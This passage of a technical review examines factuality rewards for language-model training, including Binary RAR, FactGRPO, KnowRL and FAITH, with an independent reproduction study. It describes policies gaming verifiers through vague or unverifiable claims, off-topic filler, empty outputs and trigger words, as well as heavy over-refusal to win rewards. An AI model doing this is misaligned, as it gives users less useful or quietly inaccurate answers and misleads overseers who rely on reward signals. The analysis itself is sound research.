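Because Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, claims that the documents do not cover are safe. Suppose the documents give Marta Heller's year of birth but do not mention her schooling. If the policy states a year that is 70% likely to be right, it has a 30% chance of losing the reward. An invented story about her favourite teacher carries almost no risk, and nor does a vague statement that she was born in the twentieth century. Adding a claim never raises the reward, so the policy gains nothing by inventing extra details, but it can gain by replacing claims that the verifier can check with claims that it cannot.

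The choice of documents could make it easier for an incorrect answer to escape detection. Chen, Asai and colleagues found evidence for each prompt by searching the web using the reference answer in their dataset. The stored pages therefore tend to cover the points in that answer and are less likely to address a policy's answer that takes a different approach. The researchers acknowledge that the pages may miss relevant information, but they expect the pages to expose most incorrect answers.

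This failure is also inferred. The biography tests are evidence against a large effect, because unsupported claims became much rarer, but the averages do not show how many of the remaining unsupported claims were obscure truths and how many were invented.

A stricter reward could require the documents to support every claim. Song and colleagues found that documents contradicted roughly 3% of claims and supported roughly 55%. At those rates, if claims were independent, a 25-claim answer would avoid contradiction 47% of the time but be fully supported only about once in three million attempts.

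*Enhancing Reliability* uses this stricter standard for long answers, with no KL penalty. Its training questions were written to be answerable from the stored documents, which makes full support much more likely than in the calculation. After training, 97.3% of Qwen3-4B's claims on LongFact were correct, up from 89.9%. But the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, and the number of correct ones from about 20 to 14.

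On biographies, the share of fully correct responses rose from 5% to 44%. This measure counts a refusal as correct, and a human check found that the trained model refused about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals may account for most of the improvement. The missing KL penalty probably contributed, so these results do not show how much of the loss came from requiring support.

### False alarms and missed errors

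A verifier can reject an error-free answer (a *false negative*) or accept an answer that contains an error (a *false positive*). Both mistakes matter more when the whole reward depends on one verdict. Suppose the verifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a contradiction in each correct claim. An error-free answer with 30 claims then loses its reward 26% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer with five claims. Under factual precision, one false alarm in a 30-claim answer would lower the reward by only 0.03. False alarms therefore add to the pressure to write short answers.

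Missed errors mainly benefit answers that are almost correct. If the verifier independently misses each error 30% of the time, an answer with one error gets the full reward 30% of the time, while an answer with three errors gets it only 2.7% of the time.

When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM verifier with a rule-based one, the model abstained on nearly all of the CRAG questions, answering 3.6% wrongly and practically none correctly. This probably happened because a fixed rule rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. Under TruthRL's reward, a verifier that rejects more than half of the correct answers makes abstaining the better choice, even when the model is certain of its answer. Under Binary RAR, rejecting any share of the correct answers has this effect, because an abstention contains nothing for the verifier to reject.

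*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them about mathematics and code, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow down learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

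Random errors reduce the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers from 1 to J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(0.50/β) instead of exp(1/β). In the earlier example of a model with a 20% pass rate and β = 0.5, the share of error-free answers would rise to 40% instead of 65%.

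Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another study, five of ten runs trained on a binary judge's verdicts collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Binary RAR could reward an empty output even if the verifier made no mistake, because an empty output contradicts nothing. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, since a verifier that works well on the first answers may fail on later ones.

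### A controlled test of missed errors

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how false positives affect a model learning to write code. The training tasks came from MBPP, a set of small programming problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass those tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and five used a separate set of about 100 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

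The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but did little harm to performance on new tasks, where the policies trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better. The statistical upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points. Results were similar for two other small models.

The policy earned rewards for bad programs. On tasks where the original tests were known to be weak, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all those failures and judged about half of the programs to be wrong; most of the others had failed because of faults in the stronger tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow over 400 training steps, or when Zhang continued to 800. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang suggests that training favoured existing errors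 and did not teach the model to look for weak tests.

Some of this should carry over to factuality. Binary RAR checks answers against a fixed set of pages for each prompt, so a gap in those pages can let the same false statement pass repeatedly, much as a weak test does. Zhang's results suggest that scattered gaps like these need not damage the policy in general.

Zhang's results are less reassuring about tricks that work on many prompts. A wrong program that passes one task's weak test earns nothing on other tasks, but vagueness, brevity and abstention can earn a reward on almost any factual question. Zhang also trained small models without a KL penalty, for far fewer than the 2,000 steps typical of Binary RAR, and makes no claims beyond that scale.

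### Groups without a success

If all eight answers to a prompt get the same reward, the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. The table shows how often this would happen if claims passed or failed independently.

| Claims per answer | Chance that each claim passes | Answers that pass | All eight fail | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 4.2% | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 97% | 40% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
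| 30 | 99% | 74% | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | under 0.1% | 67% |

If an answer makes 30 claims and each has a 90% chance of being correct, about 71% of groups contain no fully correct answer. If the reward penalises only contradictions, and 3% of claims are contradicted, almost every group contains both passing and failing answers, which gives the policy something to learn from. This more lenient standard also lets invented details through.

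On difficult prompts, an all-or-nothing reward may train a model to abstain because few other answers pass. If a policy abstains 5% of the time and otherwise writes 30-claim answers that pass 4.2% of the time, more than half of its rewarded answers are abstentions. When seven long answers fail and one abstention passes, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. This is another inference, but it fits the observation that models learn to abstain before they become more accurate.

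To avoid uninformative groups, *Enhancing Reliability* uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards. For its long questions without reference documents, it also starts from short questions that the model answered correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts. This saves computation but leaves out subjects the model knows nothing about, where learning to abstain would be most useful.

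### One slip or twenty

Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer with one contradiction scores the same as an answer with 20. Suppose a model improves from 20 errors in 30 claims to 10. Its precision doubles. But if errors are independent, its chance of writing an error-free answer is still only about one in 200,000, so training would almost never reward the improvement.

The pressure to avoid errors is also weakest in the worst answers. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being contradicted halves an answer's chance of passing. This lowers the expected reward by 0.40 if the answer had an 80% chance of passing, but by only 0.02 if it had a 4% chance.

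This did not prevent learning in the Binary RAR experiments. Qwen3-8B's biographies began with about 21 unsupported claims each but improved greatly, probably because the documents contradicted few of those claims and the model could shorten its answers. The model might still have learned more from the same number of answers with a reward that had more levels.

The evidence on partial credit is mixed. In their financial tests, Yin and colleagues got better results from a reward that fell gradually with the number of errors than from an all-or-nothing one. *Enhancing Reliability* compared its all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of supported claims. The share-based reward gave slightly higher accuracy per claim but little advantage in the proportion of fully correct answers. It also brings back the incentive to dilute errors with filler. Yin and colleagues' reward avoids this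 because it depends on the number of errors, not their share.

Another remedy is a separate reward for detail or quality. *Enhancing Reliability* tested three versions for long answers:

- **A density penalty** subtracts up to 0.2 from answers that a judge finds thin. The policy can still gain by leaving out detail if this raises its chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points.
- **A comparison with the starting model** gives 1 if a judge finds the new answer more informative, regardless of accuracy. It did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the starting model's long ones contained so many errors.
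- **A claim ratio** divides the number of claims by the number in the starting model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. It produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

A claim ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, so it is unsurprising that using one reduced accuracy. Counting only supported claims would remove that flaw. Wang, Yang and colleagues combined such a count with an all-or-nothing reward and a relevance judgement, but their models still covered fewer of the points that a good answer needed.

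## Do the gains survive independent tests?

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own methods on models, questions and scoring systems they chose. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. None reproduced in full, and when the researchers applied each method to the same model, the trained versions scored much like the untrained one. Binary RAR was not among the five, but *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) trained models with it, and it performed about as well as a continuous VeriScore reward.

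### Five methods in their original setups

The five methods train on different signals:

- **FLAME** fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then uses DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision.
- **FactAlign** labels an answer desirable if its score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds the model's average, and undesirable otherwise. It also labels individual sentences. An offline algorithm called KTO learns from these labels.
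- **KnowRL** uses GRPO on short questions. A correct answer earns +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1, with further terms for format and for facts in the reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** is the reproduction's name for the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer and writes the estimate into the prompt. It then trains with PPO on a learned reward and a bonus of +2, +1, −1 or −2.

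Amatya and colleagues first followed each paper's setup as closely as they could. FLAME's developers had not released any code, and the code released for other methods sometimes differed from what the papers described.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
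| FactAlign, retrained | Change in combined score | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |
| FAITH | Average precision gain from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

An independent replication found that FLAME made answers more factual, but it did not confirm the claim that FLAME does this without making them less helpful. The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge, so they could not isolate the cause of the discrepancy.

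FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one, beating its starting model by 2.7 points and making 19% fewer unsupported claims. The retrained model was smaller and was trained without a set of general preference data. The FactAlign paper also reported a slight loss without those data, so the gain probably depends on them.

KnowRL's higher accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, can be reproduced, but it is not an improvement because the published accuracy leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, the released model refused 93%, compared with 10% for its starting model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy was still higher than the starting model's, at 5.7%, because only the 35 questions it attempted were counted.

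The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The run therefore doesn't show what the method would achieve with full training.

### One model, one benchmark

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. They tested it on 495 biographies, 253 factual instructions (Alpaca-Fact), 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, once as usual and once with a filter that gave no credit for irrelevant claims, and graded the short answers with GPT-4o. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with 20 supported claims counting as full recall.

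| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1, filtered | TruthfulQA correct | SimpleQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% | 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% | 41.4% |
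| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% | 0.0% |

Only two gains over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies with the filter. One was FAITH's higher precision, which is an artifact because its answers were usually a word or two long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The other was FactGRPO's 0.017 increase in F1. On Alpaca-Fact, no method had a significant gain, with or without the filter.

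FactGRPO and FAITH also lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA. These losses came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, since the two models already scored 23.6% and 16.5% before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then changed 38 of FactGRPO's TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong.

The stage after fine-tuning changed no method's accuracy on the short questions by more than 0.7 points, and it changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of the complete recipes at this scale, but a weak test of how each reward changes a policy over a long run.

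### What each reward paid for

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. For FactGRPO, they show this with individual answers. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer received 0.93 for the factuality part of the reward. When asked about the humorist Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84. Both answers failed the relevance comparison, but passing it would have added only 0.1.

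These examples come from a first run that accidentally left out the relevance term. In a second run with the full reward, answers with more filler claims still had higher rewards on average.

The reward clearly favors filler, but there is only weak evidence that this training taught the policy to write it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, compared with 36% to 46% across the methods with long answers. On biographies, the relevance filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by only 4 points and the untrained model's by 7. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the larger drop, 15 points against 13. The reward hardly rose during training, so the policy may not have had time to exploit it.

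FAITH's reward model accepts any answer contained in the reference answer, so it can reward a fragment. But the average biography had already shrunk from 274 words to three during supervised fine-tuning on data with very short answers. It stayed at three after PPO, so the reward didn't cause the shortening or reverse it. The method also didn't teach the model to refuse. On FAITH's original question sets, the model answered practically every question, though the estimator had classed between 17% and 56% of them as unknown.

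KnowRL failed in two ways. On long prompts, its answers had more claims and lower precision than the untrained model's, and both changes again began with fine-tuning. On short questions, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below two thirds, according to the threshold formula for abstention. With the same reward, refusals reached 97% to 100% in four runs that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning, but stayed near 0.2% with that fine-tuning and the learning rate given in the paper.

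The researchers also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's answers scored highest under their own rewards, and FactGRPO's did so only because all the other answers lacked the format its reward requires. The untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's under FLAME's own reward.

Discrete values did not protect these methods. FactAlign's labels are binary, and KnowRL and FAITH mostly use a few fixed values, with a graded component in each. Unlike Binary RAR, none of these methods checks a whole answer for contradictions, so their results are not direct evidence against it. They are consistent with the failure of the thresholded VeriScore reward, which was also binary.

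*FAITH* (2026) reported that PPO with a binary reward for correctness raised the precision of Llama-3-8B by 0.7 points over fine-tuning, while PPO with the paper's own finer reward raised it by 1.52. In the reproduction, the effect of the finer reward ranged from −0.6 to +1.4 points across four datasets, so the 0.8-point difference between the two rewards may not mean much.

### Scores that depend on how they are measured

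Changes in measurement moved the scores more than training did. The table shows how much each change moved the untrained model's scores while its answers stayed the same.

| Change | Measure | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Add the relevance filter | Precision, biographies | 35.1% → 28.3% |
| Add the relevance filter | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| Check against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision, biographies | 35.1% → 14.0% |
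| Raise the recall constant K from 5 to 29 | F1, biographies | 0.442 → 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | TruthfulQA correct | 41.6% → 46.6% |

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact across the methods with long answers. These drops are upper bounds because the human audit of 300 claims found that only 55% of the filter's removals were correct. The filter removed four of about 20 supported claims from the untrained model's average Alpaca-Fact answer. If the audit's rate applies there, only about two of those four were off topic.

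Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies using only passages from each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long answers, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead over that model was statistically significant. A developer who had used Wikipedia as the evidence could therefore have reported that the training succeeded.

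A model's F1 depends on K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall. Researchers usually set K to the median across the models in a comparison, so one model's F1 depends on which other models they include. K was 29 for a single model scored alone and 5 in a group that included five versions of FAITH, which give one-word answers. This makes FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 fragile. It was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23, the median after the researchers added the second FactGRPO run.

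Replacing the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the model and the metric have the same names. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported a biography precision of 25.9% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the reproduction found about 35%. That gap is almost half the gain they reported from training.

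The audit also has limits. Two of the paper's authors labelled the claims separately, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the judgements about web evidence, and both found that 24 of the 300 "claims" were not claims. The sample contained equal numbers of claims with each combination of automatic labels, so its overall agreement rates do not describe ordinary answers. Still, VeriScore wrongly rejected claims far more often than it wrongly accepted them, so it probably underestimates precision.

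### How much the reproduction can rule out

The common benchmark used one model with 8 billion parameters and four sets of English prompts. The researchers trained it with LoRA adapters, which add a small number of new weights and freeze the original ones, so the model could change less than in full training. They trained each method once and did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

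The shorter training matters most for FactGRPO. In its original setup, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, about a tenth of the published gains after about a tenth of the steps. These small increases are consistent with the published gains being real and building up steadily, but also with noise. The fall in supported claims is harder to reconcile with the original results, which showed more detail as well as higher precision.

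Some components also differed from the originals. On the common benchmark, for instance, FLAME's fine-tuning data came partly from a much larger Llama 2 model, although the method calls for the policy's own answers. The researchers contacted all five teams about discrepancies, but only FAITH's had replied by publication. The study therefore shows that the published gains are hard to obtain from what the developers released and that modest versions of these methods do little, but not that full training would fail.

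### Binary RAR in other hands

As of October 2026, *Only Say What You Know* appears to be the only independent study that trained models with Binary RAR under that name. It is mainly about another method, which teaches a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. The study uses Binary RAR and the three-part VeriScore reward as baselines, both with GRPO and a KL penalty.

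The study tests five models on five sets of prompts that call for long answers, and scores the answers with VeriScore, run with GPT-5. It reports recall but no claim counts. The table shows averages over the five sets.

| Model | Precision: start | VeriScore | Binary RAR | Recall: start | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
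| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

Neither reward had a consistent advantage. Binary RAR had the higher precision on two models and VeriScore on three, and their average F1 scores differed by less than 0.7 points on every model. The largest gap in precision, 2.4 points on Qwen3-8B, came almost entirely from the Factory prompts. On those prompts, Binary RAR's precision was 10.7 points higher and its recall 11.2 points lower, so the model trained with it seems to have gained precision by giving less detail.

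More surprisingly, Binary RAR did not improve biography precision in this study. Precision fell during training from 30.7% to 29.6% with Qwen3-8B and from 26.3% to 23.2% with Qwen3-4B. In the original experiments, Binary RAR cut the hallucination rate in Qwen3-8B's long answers by more than a third.

On the two Llama models, recall rose by 10 to 13 points under both rewards, while precision stayed level or fell slightly. An all-or-nothing reward should make answers shorter, so something else probably caused the rise. The researchers had first trained the Llama models to reason before answering, and that training may explain the rise if the starting scores were measured before it.

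These figures do not refute the original results. The description of the baselines gives formulas for both rewards but omits the values of β, λ and μ, the number of training steps and the name of Binary RAR's verifier. Earlier results showed that Binary RAR depends heavily on β, and a short run or a strong penalty would leave a policy close to the initial model. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Still, a reward that works only after careful tuning is less useful than the original figures suggest.

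The study also does not settle Chen, Asai and colleagues' claim that Binary RAR preserves general capabilities. Precision and recall cannot test this claim, because two policies can score the same on both even if only one stays on topic.

The study's own method uses a discrete label and raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8%, though recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. The method marks a reasoning step as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported exceeds a threshold, and thresholds around 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. GPT-5 then removes or softens whatever depends on unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the result. Because the labels guide imitation rather than serve as a reward, the model has no opportunity to search for answers that just pass the threshold. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so this was not an independent test.

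### Tests of similar rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested how an all-or-nothing reward similar to Binary RAR affects other skills. With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully supported rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage of the points a good answer needed fell from 0.459 to 0.334. The model also did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Its win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and its score on CL-bench, where answers must satisfy a checklist, fell from 0.126 to 0.090. The DeepSeek model's CL-bench score fell from 0.064 to 0.017.

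This is a loss of skills, but the reward required support for every sentence, which gives a policy a stronger incentive than Binary RAR does to say less.

Wang, Yang and colleagues got better results by making the binary check one part of a larger reward:

R = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

G is the all-or-nothing reward, C is coverage of the checklist, and W is the relevance term from the three-part reward. An answer with one unsupported sentence can still receive a reward of up to 0.5. With this reward, 27.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported, coverage rose to 0.499, and the creative-writing win rate rose to 29.2%. The gain in accuracy was much smaller than with the binary check alone, but both models improved on all these measures.

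An all-or-nothing reward has also worked when the model receives source documents with the question. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 0 if every checked claim in an answer is right and −1 otherwise. One copy of the model turns the answer's claims, mainly numbers, into questions. Another copy answers these questions from the documents without seeing the original answer, so it cannot simply agree with that answer. The paper reports substantially fewer hallucinations than the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an improvement that reflects both the blind check and the strict reward.

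*ConRub-Med* (2026) compared two ways of scoring answers to medical questions against a checklist. Binary scoring either gave or withheld credit for each criterion, while three-level scoring also subtracted credit for incorrect content. Binary scoring led to higher rewards in training (about 0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3, against 51.5). It also led to longer answers, which can touch on more criteria, and it did not penalise false statements. Binary RAR also uses two values but does penalise false statements, so the weakness comes from how the values are defined rather than from having only two.
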